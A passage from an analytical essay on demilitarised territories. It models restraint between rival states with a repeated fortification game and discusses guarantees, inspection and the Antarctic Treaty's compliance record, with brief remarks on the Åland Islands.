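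These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns what would have happened if France had marched and the other concerns whether any French government was likely to order it. France was probably strong enough to drive the German troops out of the zone, at the risk of a longer war. But it did not want to, and Hitler guessed this. As in 1870, the willingness to enforce the terms gave out before the ability to do so, and Germany stopped believing in the guarantee.

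### The years that guarantees bought

A defender of guarantees could accept all of this and still think guarantees were worth having. Lippert points out that more than fifteen years passed between the treaties of 1919 and Germany's new wars of aggression, arguably long enough for the states to settle their differences. On this view, a guarantee gives other countries time, and they are responsible for how they use it.

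The Black Sea clauses fit this defence well. Granville told the Lords that Turkey had no armed vessel of its own in 1856 but had one of the most powerful fleets in the world by 1871. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister who made the peace, may have expected no more of them. Different people had told Granville that Palmerston expected the clauses to last seven years, ten years, or at least the rest of his own life, and they were still in force when he died in 1865. Disraeli dismissed the reported remarks as banter, but Granville added that Palmerston had officially warned the Turks to expect war with Russia within ten years and to put their forces and finances in order.

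The guarantee is harder to credit for the years the Rhineland stayed demilitarised. Allied soldiers were in the territory for most of the first ten years. Germany, which Versailles had limited to an army of 100,000 men, was then in no condition to challenge France, and it openly reintroduced conscription only in 1935. Russia had also come out of the Crimean War exhausted. Both countries probably held back partly because they were weak, which would have kept their soldiers and ships away for a time even without an outside guarantee.

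The guarantors also let their military position weaken during the quiet years. Until 1932 British governments planned defence spending on the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years. This saved money while Germany was weak, but it left Britain with few forces to send when it was obliged to act on the guarantee. A long period of compliance can lower q because it makes the forces behind the guarantee look unnecessary.

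Critics can reply that a guarantee which lapses when the state most wants the territory has failed the only time it mattered. The Rhineland case supports them, since Germany was rearming and its leader intended to expand eastwards, so V was rising just as q fell. The Black Sea case supports them less well. Russia was under no immediate threat in 1870 and hardly used the rights it recovered, but prestige was enough reason to end the regime once nobody would fight for it. Turkey, by contrast, asked the other parties for permission to refortify the Straits in 1936 and got it.

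In these two histories, force restored a demilitarised zone only once, when France acted in 1920. France shared a border with Germany, had soldiers within a few days' march and expected to be attacked first if the zone disappeared. Britain, which had promised to act but lay across the sea, let the ban lapse both times.

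## Restraint held by mutual threats of retaliation

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Each could easily tell whether the other had resumed testing and could then resume its own, so they did not need an outside power to punish a breach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, counts this ability to detect and answer a breach as part of the treaty's appeal. Two states that both want to fortify an island might restrain each other in the same way, if they care enough about what happens after a breach.

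### The island game, year after year

The payoff table for the island game covered a single decision. Suppose instead that A and B decide every year, with no known end, whether to fortify, and that c is now the yearly cost of maintaining the fortifications. Each state values next year's payoffs at a fraction δ of this year's, those of the year after at δ², and so on. This *discount factor* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient state. Both states follow a grim trigger, a rule under which they leave the island empty until either state fortifies it, and after that both fortify permanently.

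If A keeps the rule, it gets 0 every year. If A breaks it, A gets u − c this year and u − c − d in every later year, because B has fortified too. In other words, A gains u − c every year starting now and loses d every year starting next year. An income of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ) if it starts now and δ/(1 − δ) if it starts next year. Breaking the rule is therefore worth

(u − c)/(1 − δ) − δd/(1 − δ).

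A does at least as well by abstaining if this total is no greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

δ ≥ (u − c)/d.

B has good reason to carry out its threat, because in the payoff table a state does better by fortifying if its rival has fortified.

So far B has answered after one year. The *detection lag* is the time between the start of a breach and the moment the other parties can answer it, so it includes the time they need to prepare a reply. If B's satellites photograph a new battery within a month but B needs two years to build its own, the lag is just over two years. With a lag of k years, A still gains u − c from the start, but it begins to lose d only after k years. The loss is then worth δ^k × d/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes

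δ^k ≥ (u − c)/d.

Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time. His version multiplies the lag by the rate at which states discount the future, so halving either one strengthens restraint by the same amount.

The table applies both conditions to invented values, with c = 1 throughout. The last column gives the longest lag, in whole years, that restraint can survive if δ is 0.9.

| Use value (u) | Denial value (d) | Lowest δ that sustains restraint with a one-year lag | Longest lag at δ = 0.9 |
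|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 years |
| 6 | 6 | 0.83 | 1 year |
| 8 | 6 | none (the ratio is 1.17) | none |
| 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 11 years |
| 8 | 12 | 0.58 | 5 years |

When u is 8 and d is 6, both states prefer two garrisons to an empty island, so the threat of ending restraint deters neither of them, however patient they are. If d rises from 6 to 10, patience can help, because each state now has something to lose by breaking a ban. In the single-shot game, a high denial value only made both states want one.

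In peacetime a δ of 0.5 is easy to meet, since few governments value next year at only half of this one. But δ also depends on how likely a state thinks restraint is to last. Suppose A would have a δ of 0.95 if peace were certain, but sees an even chance that war will end the restraint within the year whatever A does. Its δ is then 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, so A breaks the rule even though the island is worth no more to it than before. If u were 6, a one-in-eight chance of war would be enough to make A break the rule.

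The approach of war usually raises u as well. The regime may still survive because a hostile garrison also does more damage in wartime, which raises d. If u doubles from 4 to 8 and d doubles from 6 to 12, the required δ rises only from 0.5 to 0.58. A state's growing need for the territory therefore endangers the regime most when its fear of the rival's garrison does not grow too.

### Unequal parties and land with one owner

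The regime lasts only if both states find restraint worthwhile, so if they are equally patient, its survival depends on the state with the higher ratio. Suppose A still has u = 4 and d = 6, but B has u = 5 and d = 5, perhaps because its cities lie further from the island. A needs a δ of at least 0.5 and B needs at least 0.8. If both have a δ of 0.7, A would keep the rule indefinitely but B would break it at once, even though the average of the two ratios is below 0.7.

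A could pay B 1 a year for as long as the island stays empty. B would then lose 6 a year instead of 5 by breaching the rule, which would lower its ratio to 4/6, or 0.67. A would lose only 5 by ending the arrangement, which would raise its own ratio to 3/5, or 0.6. Both states would then keep the rule. A payment of 2 would be too much, because A's ratio would rise to 0.75 and A would break the rule instead. Fearon finds more generally that lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to renege.

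The argument so far assumes that either state can put guns on the island. On Svalbard or Åland only the owner can do so without invading, so the rival cannot respond to a breach by arming the territory too. The owner then compares its gain with the harm the rival could do elsewhere, h, and the condition for restraint becomes δ^k ≥ (u − c)/h. The harm might come from missiles on the rival's own coast, a trade embargo or, in some proposals about AI, sabotage of the other side's project. With u = 4, restraint requires a δ of at least 0.75 if h is 4, and is impossible if h is 2. Harm counts towards h only if the rival would otherwise have held it back, so missiles that it plans to deploy anyway do not deter a breach.

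Mutual threats of retaliation probably helped sustain the naval agreements of 1922. Japan could not put guns on American islands in the Pacific, but it could have started building warships again if the United States had fortified them.

### Why patience can delay an agreement

Fearon shows that a long future can also hurt, by keeping states from reaching a deal. In his model, two states first hold out over which of two agreements to adopt, and the one that gives in first gets the terms it likes less. They then enforce the agreement through threats of retaliation. The more a state cares about the future, the more it gains from better terms and the less it minds waiting another year for them.

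In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more to a state than the worse one, and leaders discount future payoffs by 10% a year. In the equilibrium with the longest delays, they reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time. If they discounted by 5% instead, his formulas imply that the figure would be about 39% and the average delay would rise from one year to two. Fearon does not claim that patience always causes a stalemate. When states can split the difference in many ways, bargaining theory gives no clear answer.

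The early Cold War fits the pattern. In a June 1955 memo, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power without getting enough in return. Fearon reads the memo as showing that the government found the arms race costly but expected better terms if it held out. The two sides also spent six years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They disagreed mainly over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its soil and how inspectors would conduct them. In 1963 they settled for a narrower ban that required no such inspections.

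Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* starts from the same tension, that both sides can gain from a deal but each wants the best terms. It argues that both sides need to be open to a deal in principle before it is useful to ask how to enforce one.

Threats of retaliation deter breaches most when demilitarisation is permanent, because each state then has the most to lose. But permanence also gives each state the most reason to dispute where the boundary runs and which buildings count as military. A temporary ban would lower those stakes, though each state would have less to lose from a breach as the ban neared its end.

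Fearon gives another reason not to judge how well enforcement works from the agreements that exist. States that expect any deal to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously, so they probably created demilitarised zones only where they expected retaliation or some other form of enforcement to work.

### Inspection that reveals too much

A state can shorten the detection lag by letting the other side inspect. If the lag fell almost to zero, δ^k would be close to 1, and restraint would hold whenever both states preferred an empty island to one they had both fortified.

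In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) reach a similar result in a model where one state may arm in secret and the other can reward it for not arming. They find that if inspection had no side effects, the two could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. A slow response to cheating would not prevent a deal, because the inspecting state would respond no more slowly than it would have without one, and both states would save the cost of arming. In an online appendix, they show that the main results also hold when both sides may arm, as on the island.

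Coe and Vaynman argue that such deals are usually blocked, and therefore rare, because inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn how to attack the place they are inspecting. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American negotiator who had denied that inspectors would spy, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Inspection has to be thorough enough to deter cheating without giving the inspecting state such an advantage that it would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. Sometimes no agreement is possible because the least inspection that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow.

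Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was covertly helping his opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had not also endangered Saddam. That is a strong claim, since Washington was already trying to overthrow his government, but the account does explain why a state with no banned weapons might turn inspectors away.

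The same problem shaped arms control between the world wars. Battleships were huge and took years to build, so spies could spot one long before it was ready for use, and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed them, because states could quickly turn conscripts and civilian factories to military use. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. Ministers feared that France would then stop believing in the British guarantee of the Rhineland.

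Negotiators can sometimes reduce the danger that inspections will reveal too much. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at almost any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. The treaty it eventually made with the Soviet Union had narrower inspections. American planners had devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

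An empty territory should be easier to inspect than a missile factory. Coe and Vaynman argue that the danger of an inspection depends on what other secrets lie near the thing being inspected, and a territory with no forces in it has few. The danger is greater if inspectors must also visit the mainland bases from which troops could reach the territory. Better technology may not remove this danger. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a study of small satellites and AI in arms control, points out that the information states need to verify an agreement can also give them a military advantage.

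### Threats that nobody carries out

Retaliation takes resources, and by the time a state retaliates, its threat has already failed to deter. In the island game this hardly matters, because B is better off fortifying once A has done so. But suppose B has no use for a garrison of its own (u = 0) and only wants A kept out. After a breach, a garrison would leave B worse off by another 1 a year and would not reduce the harm from A's guns. B might accept that loss for a few years to push A out, but A could reasonably bet that it won't. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, a state may tolerate its rival's arming when it has too little reason to respond.

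Threats to retaliate are therefore more believable when retaliating would also benefit the state that does it. Resuming nuclear tests would have given the United States useful data as well as punishing the Soviet Union. An embargo over a fortified island would be mostly a loss for the state that imposed it.

A breach can also be too small to trigger a reply. Suppose A builds up its garrison in ten equal steps, each of which raises A's payoff by 0.3 a year and lowers B's by 0.6. If B's only threat is to fortify fully, which would leave B with a payoff of −3 a year, B does better to tolerate the first four steps. A then gains 1.2 a year without facing retaliation.

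B can avoid this by matching each step with an equal one. Each step then leaves A worse off once B has replied, and the δ needed to deter it is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, the same as for a full garrison. However, B has to notice the step first, and small steps are harder to see. If δ is 0.9, restraint fails when B takes seven years to discover that a weather station has become a radar post. The British Admiralty was relaxed about spies missing small excesses in a ship's tonnage, because they would easily detect a large one. That is reassuring only if small excesses would become visible by the time they added up to something important.

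It is unclear how common gradual cheating is. Lippert lists, among the questions that still need research, how often deliberate violations occur and what happens after them.

A state may also retaliate against a breach that never happened. Under a grim trigger, one such mistake ends restraint permanently. If there is a 2% chance each year that one state wrongly concludes the other has fortified, the regime has about an even chance of lasting 34 years. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state has less reason to protect an arrangement that may collapse anyway. Coe and Vaynman think that a modest rate of false alarms would leave their results mostly unchanged, but that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain.

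States can limit the damage from a mistake by retaliating for a fixed period and then returning to restraint. With d = 6 and δ = 0.9, two years of retaliation are enough to deter a state with u = 4, but deterring a state with u = 6 takes eight years. The more the parties need the territory, the longer retaliation after a mistake therefore has to last. Fearon used the grim trigger for convenience and says that none of his main results depends critically on it.

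None of these remedies helps if the breach itself decides the contest. Fearon notes that threats of retaliation may not be enough when a move shifts power so far that later retaliation has little effect. An island with room for only one garrison is an example. War on the Rocks raises a similar doubt about AI, where a race that might give one state a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

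### Retaliation with outside help

Retaliation should fail at different times from a guarantee, because the retaliating state is responding to direct harm rather than keeping a promise. A guarantee is weakest when the guarantor is busy elsewhere, as France was in 1870. Restraint between rivals should still hold in that situation, but it is at risk when one of them expects war soon or sees a way to win before the other can retaliate. France's conduct in 1920 had elements of both a guarantee and retaliation, because it was enforcing a treaty in its own defence.

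Outsiders can support retaliation without punishing anyone themselves. A neutral inspector could tell each state only whether the other is complying, which would shorten the detection lag without exposing military secrets. Coe and Vaynman see this as one way around the inspection problem, provided both sides trust the inspector to report accurately on compliance and keep everything else secret. Iraq had little reason for such trust after what the CIA had done. Lippert sees no true central authority behind the agreements he studied, but he finds that the involvement of third-party states mattered more to their success than any other factor he measured.

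Outside powers can also increase the harm an owner would suffer for a breach. If a rival can inflict only 2 a year on an owner with u = 4, restraint fails however patient the owner is. If the owner also expects to lose 2 a year through sanctions by other states, the total rises to 4 a year and a δ of 0.75 is enough for restraint to hold. But half of the deterrent would come from states that the breach may not harm, and the owner has to judge, as Germany did in 1936, whether they would act.

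## Why the Antarctic Treaty has held

There is no record of any state fortifying Antarctica since the Antarctic Treaty entered into force in 1961, even though no outside power has promised to act if one did. A rival that wanted to respond with its own base would also have to supply it across one of the emptiest oceans in the world. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the treaty on 1 December 1959. It now has 58 parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research Vessels and Scientific Leadership in Antarctica*.

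### The bargain of 1959

The treaty covers all land, ice and water south of 60 degrees south. Article I reserves this area for peaceful purposes and bans any military measure, such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It allows military personnel and equipment for science or other peaceful purposes. The American armed forces, for example, keep a joint task force for Antarctic support (Boan, *READOUT*, 2026).

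Whether soldiers comply with the Antarctic Treaty depends on what they do there. An air force crew may fly in fuel for a laboratory but may not rehearse an assault. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy, by contrast, banned stationing military units on Pantelleria whatever their task, so an inspector would only have had to find a unit there to establish a breach.

Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway claim parts of Antarctica, and the Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap. The United States and Russia maintain that they have grounds for claims of their own. Under Article IV, no state has to give up a claim or recognise another state's. The article also bars new claims and the enlargement of existing ones while the treaty is in force (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). Nothing a state does in that time can strengthen its claim, so a garrison would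 not improve its title to the land. In the island game, this removes one part of the use value (u).

Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, though a station may run on nuclear power. CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, by the former US diplomat William Muntean, explains that the claimants insisted on Articles I and V because they had agreed not to enforce their claims and did not want anyone to threaten their homelands from land they could no longer administer.

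Article VII lets each party that can vote at treaty meetings send observers to any place in Antarctica at any time. They may inspect every station, all equipment, and ships and aircraft where these load or unload, and may also observe from the air. Parties must announce their expeditions, stations, military personnel and military equipment in advance. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) describes these duties as mutual assurance because they let each party see that the others are keeping the rules.

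The treaty provides very few remedies once an inspector finds a breach. It has a small secretariat in Buenos Aires but no body that oversees compliance, as NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes. The parties can negotiate or go to arbitration, but an accused state can keep a dispute out of the International Court of Justice by withholding its consent. The Åland convention of 1921 did not allow such a veto.

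### What the negotiators wanted

In 1924 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes declared that the United States would not recognise sovereignty over land that nobody could settle. According to Muntean's history of US policy, Washington later secretly considered making its own claim in Antarctica before it supported leaving the continent without sovereigns.

By the late 1950s, violence between Argentina, Britain and Chile over their overlapping claims in Antarctica was becoming more likely. The United States also feared that the Soviet Union might soon put nuclear weapons on the continent, according to *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019). Negotiators could build on the recent success of the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when scientists from twelve countries had worked together in Antarctica. President Eisenhower invited those twelve countries to negotiate.

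American officials did not want to commit to terms in Antarctica that they might oppose elsewhere. Musto's *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019) finds that they first justified the plan to demilitarise the continent as an isolated measure. The Defense Department still feared that it would set a precedent for outer space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did repeat the Antarctic ban in nearly identical language.

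The nuclear ban was harder for Washington to accept. *Cold Calculations*, an article on the ban's origins, argues that no nation opposed it more than the United States, which wanted to preserve its own rights. Argentina did the most to have the ban cover peaceful explosions, such as those for engineering.

Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation, came to accept the idea of the treaty as a precedent. He told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the inspections would protect the parties against violations and provide "practical experience in the detailed processes of international inspection". He also thought the United States would lose credibility if it rejected the treaty while calling for verified arms control elsewhere.

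The Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its own soil for years but accepted them in Antarctica. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspection would explain the difference, since there are few military secrets near a polar station for an inspector to learn. The United States insisted that each country be allowed to inspect alone. It had tried inspecting jointly with several countries during the Korean War and found it difficult.

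### What inspectors have found

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at two American stations. The United States followed in 1964, and the sites it visited included two Soviet ones. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the American team to remember that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative. The United States published the findings.

The treaty's secretariat had counted 60 inspections by early 2024, according to CSIS, and an American one in January 2026 brings the total to at least 61. The United States has inspected most often, but CSIS gave its total as 17 in 2024, while the White House (2024) gave 15 and Muntean (2026), in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, counts the January 2026 inspection as the sixteenth. Britain has visited the most sites, 138 in eight inspections. China has inspected twice, in 1990 and 2015, and Russia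 joined the United States for two inspections in 2012.

In 2020 an American team led by Muntean inspected a South Korean station, an Italian one and the site where China was building its Qinling station. The inspectors had access to every part of each station and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. Soldiers were present at the Italian and South Korean stations, as the treaty allows. Australia also inspected several stations that season, including Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections* describes a high level of compliance.

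In January 2026 the United States inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills in East Antarctica. The Russian news agency TASS reported that five observers spent more than three hours at Russia's Progress station and looked at its laboratories, radio room and power supply. The Russian institute that runs the station said the visit had confirmed that its work met international requirements. This is the institute's own account, though the treaty parties, including Russia, welcomed the American report in May.

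These findings are reassuring, but they cover only the stations that inspectors visited, on the days they were there. Some Antarctic facilities have never been inspected, Press and McGee point out, because ships and aircraft are expensive and the weather often prevents travel. Nobody had inspected Russia's Soyuz station until Australian observers went there in 2010, according to the Australian Antarctic Program, and Molodezhnaya went 37 years between inspections on the ground. Inspectors also give most stations some notice for safety reasons. The American team in 2020 gave about 36 hours, enough time to hide a rifle or delete a file but not to dismantle a missile battery.

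Inspections are also unevenly spread, because claimant states mostly inspect the areas they claim, where they have ships and know the terrain. All six inspections by Argentina and Chile have been in areas they claim.

### Four explanations and one record

Outside enforcement, mutual retaliation and low military value could each explain why Antarctica has stayed demilitarised. States may also keep the treaty because they gain from the science and the frozen territorial claims. The table gives a prediction that distinguishes each explanation from the others.

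| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outside enforcement | States breach the ban when the strongest power stops watching | No known military breach in the six years between American inspections |
| Mutual retaliation | States answer suspicious behaviour with similar steps | Many parties failed to report their activities, and none is known to have armed in response |
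| Low military value | States refuse the same terms where they have more to lose | Moscow refused open inspection in space, and Washington refused full demilitarisation of the seabed |
| Science and frozen claims | States pay to take part and compete for a say in decisions | Membership grew from 12 to 58, and three states are seeking a vote |

Enforcement is the explanation with the least support. The United States has the largest presence in Antarctica and would be the obvious enforcer, but it has never promised the other parties to expel a garrison. Its absence between 2020 and 2026 is only weak evidence against it, because a hidden breach was least likely to be discovered in those years.

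Retaliation is more plausible, since a state that built a military base would put the treaty's freeze on territorial claims at risk. The claimants accepted the freeze in return for a continent without military bases, so if one were built, they could treat the bargain as over and start enforcing their claims. The United States and Russia could then make claims too. China has no claim and might lose the freedom the treaty gives it to build where it likes, such as at its Qinling station, which is in an area that New Zealand claims.

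Two cases suggest, though, that this threat is not the main reason for restraint. It should have restrained Argentina and Britain least in 1982, when they were already fighting over the Falkland Islands and had little left to hold back, but they did not extend the war to Antarctica, where their claims overlap. When China filed no annual reports from 2017 to 2022, other governments responded with complaints and, eventually, an inspection. They would probably have done more if they had believed a rival might be arming.

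The argument that the treaty has held because Antarctica has little military value rests on comparisons with other places. Musto observes that the continent was already demilitarised, so no state had to dismantle anything. The Arctic is also icy and remote, but it includes Russian and American territory, and submarines with nuclear weapons have patrolled its waters for decades. When the same governments negotiated over space and the ocean floor, each held out for weaker terms on the point that mattered to it. The Soviet Union insisted that visits to installations in space be reciprocal and agreed in advance, and the United States limited the seabed ban to nuclear weapons.

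*Pax Antarctica*, an article from the 1980s in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, adds that military interest had fallen partly because new technology had made the continent less strategically important. It also credits the stable balance between East and West, which suggests the treaty could be at risk if that balance changed, but the treaty survived the collapse of the Soviet Union a few years later.

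The treaty would hardly have needed such open inspections if Antarctica had been of no military value to anyone. The American fear of Soviet missiles suggests that the denial value (d) was substantial even though the use value was small, which is the most favourable combination in the island game.

The gains from taking part explain why states invest so much in a place they do not want to fight over, which its low value does not explain. For 2026 the US Congress provided $700 million for polar research and operations, although the administration had asked for $500 million. *Pax Antarctica* argues that the freeze lets states gain from cooperation without losing anything they care about, and that demilitarisation saves them the cost of competing. It is hard to say how much of the spending is for science, because a station also gives a country a political presence and helps it qualify for a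 vote, and a government could want both without caring much about research.

Antarctica probably has no military bases mainly because states have little use for them there, and the seven claimants have stayed in the treaty mainly because it freezes the dispute over their territorial claims. Fear of losing that freeze may deter a state tempted to break the treaty, but no known case has tested this.

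### How much the treaty asked for

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a general doubt about this kind of success in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had noticed that states usually keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations, and had concluded that most breaches come from unclear rules or a lack of means, and that advice and better administration do more good than penalties.

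Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states choose which treaties to sign and may mostly sign undemanding ones. They called a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently than they would without it. Suppose one state would have stationed no soldiers on an island anyway, and another would have stationed 5,000. The first would comply perfectly with a ban without changing its behaviour. The second would be tempted to cheat, so the ban would need a credible threat of punishment. A long record of compliance by states like the first therefore cannot show that states like the second would comply without enforcement.

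The Antarctic ban on military bases looks like an undemanding agreement. Compliance has been high without enforcement, and the ban stopped no known military plans. Its defenders can reply that peace was not secure in 1959. Three claimants were in a dispute that could have turned violent, and the two superpowers were competing nearly everywhere else. Each superpower might have built a base merely because it feared the other would, in which case the treaty prevented an arms race that neither had planned.

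This reply has some force, but American fears of Soviet missiles are not evidence that Moscow meant to send any. The treaty's other articles are better evidence that it was demanding. The Soviet Union admitted foreign inspectors, the claimants stopped enforcing their claims, and the United States accepted a nuclear ban it had opposed. Each gave up something it valued in 1959, so their compliance with these articles is stronger evidence of cooperation than the absence of forts.

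States comply poorly with the duty to report, although reporting takes little effort. Only 10 of the 29 voting parties filed an annual report in each of the ten years before the 2023 meeting, and many of the reports left out required information. States seem to neglect even a modest duty when nobody minds much.

A treaty can come to constrain governments more even if its text stays the same. The ban on military bases would become harder to accept for any government that found a military use for Antarctica.

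### Satellite stations and undeclared soldiers

The current concern is dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses. China opened Qinling, its fifth Antarctic station, in February 2024 and is planning a sixth. The Soufan Center (2026) cites a report that China's four older stations can act as reference stations for BeiDou, the Chinese counterpart to GPS. A reference station compares satellite signals with its own known position to help correct their errors, and these corrections can help guide missiles as well as research ships.

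Qinling's ground station can also be dual-use. A report quoted by The Soufan Center suggests that it might intercept communications from Australia and New Zealand and track rockets launched from those countries. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) describes Chinese research facilities as important to China's rivalry with the United States in space. Other countries have such equipment too. Muntean's advice to Washington on dual-use technology also covers the infrastructure of the American, Russian and European navigation systems.

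Whether an antenna breaches Article I depends on its use, and an inspector can see the antenna but not who receives its data in Beijing or Washington. Press and McGee acknowledge the criticism that inspections cannot detect dual use or covert militarisation, but do not try to settle whether it is right.

Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, has made a more serious allegation, telling China Decoded that the US administration believes China has undeclared soldiers, and probably intelligence officers, at Antarctic stations. He offered no evidence. The Modern War Institute reports that China's embassy in Washington has said China's activities are consistent with the treaty system.

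Even if Gray is right about the soldiers, whether they breached Article I would depend on what they were doing. A soldier who runs a generator at a research station does not breach it, although his government should have announced him under Article VII. According to the treaty's secretariat, almost no party reports its plans for military personnel and equipment. Undeclared soldiers would therefore put China in breach of a duty that most other parties also neglect.

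The failures to report are documented breaches, while the claims about intelligence gathering and hidden military staff are suspicions, some of them reasonable. China's new stations are lawful in themselves. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do* explains that China and Russia may build wherever they choose, without any international body's approval, if they follow the rules on transparency and the environment.

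### The meeting in Hiroshima

The 29 voting parties meet every year and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, an overwhelming majority wanted to give emperor penguins special protection. China and Russia opposed it, according to Jiji Press's *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026). The parties also failed to agree on voting rights for Belarus, Canada and Türkiye. Ukraine has blocked Belarus since Russia's full-scale invasion, while China and Russia have blocked Canada, the Daily Maverick (2026) reports.

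The meeting did agree on a resolution that bears on demilitarisation. It urges governments to redouble their efforts to report their activities, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, though critics noted that this only repeats an existing duty. *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reports that the minutes came out unusually early, after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea had pressed for more openness.

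The Strategist's *Amid discord and disagreement, the Antarctic Treaty System is failing* (2026) is much more pessimistic and calls the core of the system rotten. Part of its evidence is a count of working papers, the documents in which voting parties propose decisions. Russia submitted three in 2024, two in 2025 and one in 2026, while China submitted one in 2024, one in 2025 and none in 2026. The article concludes that both countries have clearly reduced their engagement.

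These numbers are too small to be strong evidence, especially for China, whose decline is a single paper. Over the same years, the United States went from four papers to none and back to four. In 2025 it registered late and contributed little else, according to the Daily Maverick (2025), but in January 2026 it was inspecting stations again. China also seems to have proposed its own marine protected area after a decade of blocking other countries' proposals (Walters, 2026, *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*). A government losing interest in Antarctic rules would be unlikely to try to rewrite them.

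The disputes at the Hiroshima meeting were mostly about wildlife, tourism and membership, with the war in Ukraine in the background. Deadlock on these subjects blocks new rules but leaves the ban on military bases in force, because the ban needs no annual renewal. Even The Strategist doubts that militarisation is still a principal concern for Australia. The deadlock could still harm the treaty over time if states that gain nothing from the meetings come to value it less. OSW thinks China, whose main economic interest in the region is now marine life such as krill, may turn to minerals after 2048.

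### What a real military need would look like

A state would have a military need for Antarctica if a site there could do something important for its defence better than ships, satellites or bases elsewhere. The most plausible use today is communicating with satellites. A satellite in polar orbit passes near the South Pole on every circuit, so a station there can communicate with it far more often than one near the equator.

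In peacetime a government can meet much of its need for satellite data with a civilian ground station, so it has little reason to break the treaty openly. The risk would rise in a war. If the station helped one side aim its weapons, the other side would want to jam or destroy it. The owner would then need to hold the ground, not just receive data there, which would give it a reason to send guards and air defences.

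Early signs of a breach might include a building closed to inspectors, a power supply much larger than the research requires, armed staff, or equipment with no scientific users. None of these alone would prove a breach, though refusing to admit inspectors would itself violate Article VII. The American inspectors in 2020 could go everywhere they asked to.

If states came to need Antarctica more for their defence, the present pace of inspection would also be too slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would make a net gain of only 0.2 a year from its own base and suffer a loss of 3 from a rival's. With a discount factor of 0.9, the retaliation condition holds if a base is detected within 25 years. If the gain rises to 2, the base must be detected within 3 years, which is half the time between the last two American inspections. Satellite photographs would reveal a runway or a missile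 battery much sooner, so slow detection is mainly a problem for equipment inside existing stations.

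## Emergency clauses, treaty revision and claims of self-defence

Finland, Norway, Turkey and Greece all own territory that a treaty restricts, and each has wanted to defend it. Finland relied on an *emergency clause*, a treaty provision that lets a state defend the demilitarised territory if it is attacked or threatened. Norway interprets its treaty duties narrowly. Turkey asked the other parties for a new treaty, while Greece sent in troops and argued that this was lawful. No state has yet needed Antarctica for its defence, so the Antarctic Treaty has not been tested in this way.

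### What Finland may do on Åland

Four instruments govern Åland. None of them contains a way out, as The Northern Voices' *170 Years Without a Garrison* (2026) points out.

| Year | Parties | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1856 | Britain, France and Russia | Russia may not fortify the islands or keep a military or naval establishment there |
| 1921 | Finland, Sweden and eight other states, but not Russia | Finland may not fortify the islands, and nobody may use them for war |
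| 1940 | Finland and the Soviet Union | Finland may not fortify the islands or put them at the disposal of foreign forces |
| 1947 | Finland and the Allied victors, including the Soviet Union | The islands stay demilitarised, as they were when the treaty was made |

The 1921 convention, as printed in the UK Treaty Series, allows Finland some military activity even in peacetime. Besides ordinary police, Finland may temporarily send in armed forces if exceptional circumstances require them to keep order. One or two of its light warships may visit and anchor, and in specially important circumstances it may add other surface ships totalling up to 6,000 tons. Its military aircraft may fly over the islands but may land only if forced to.

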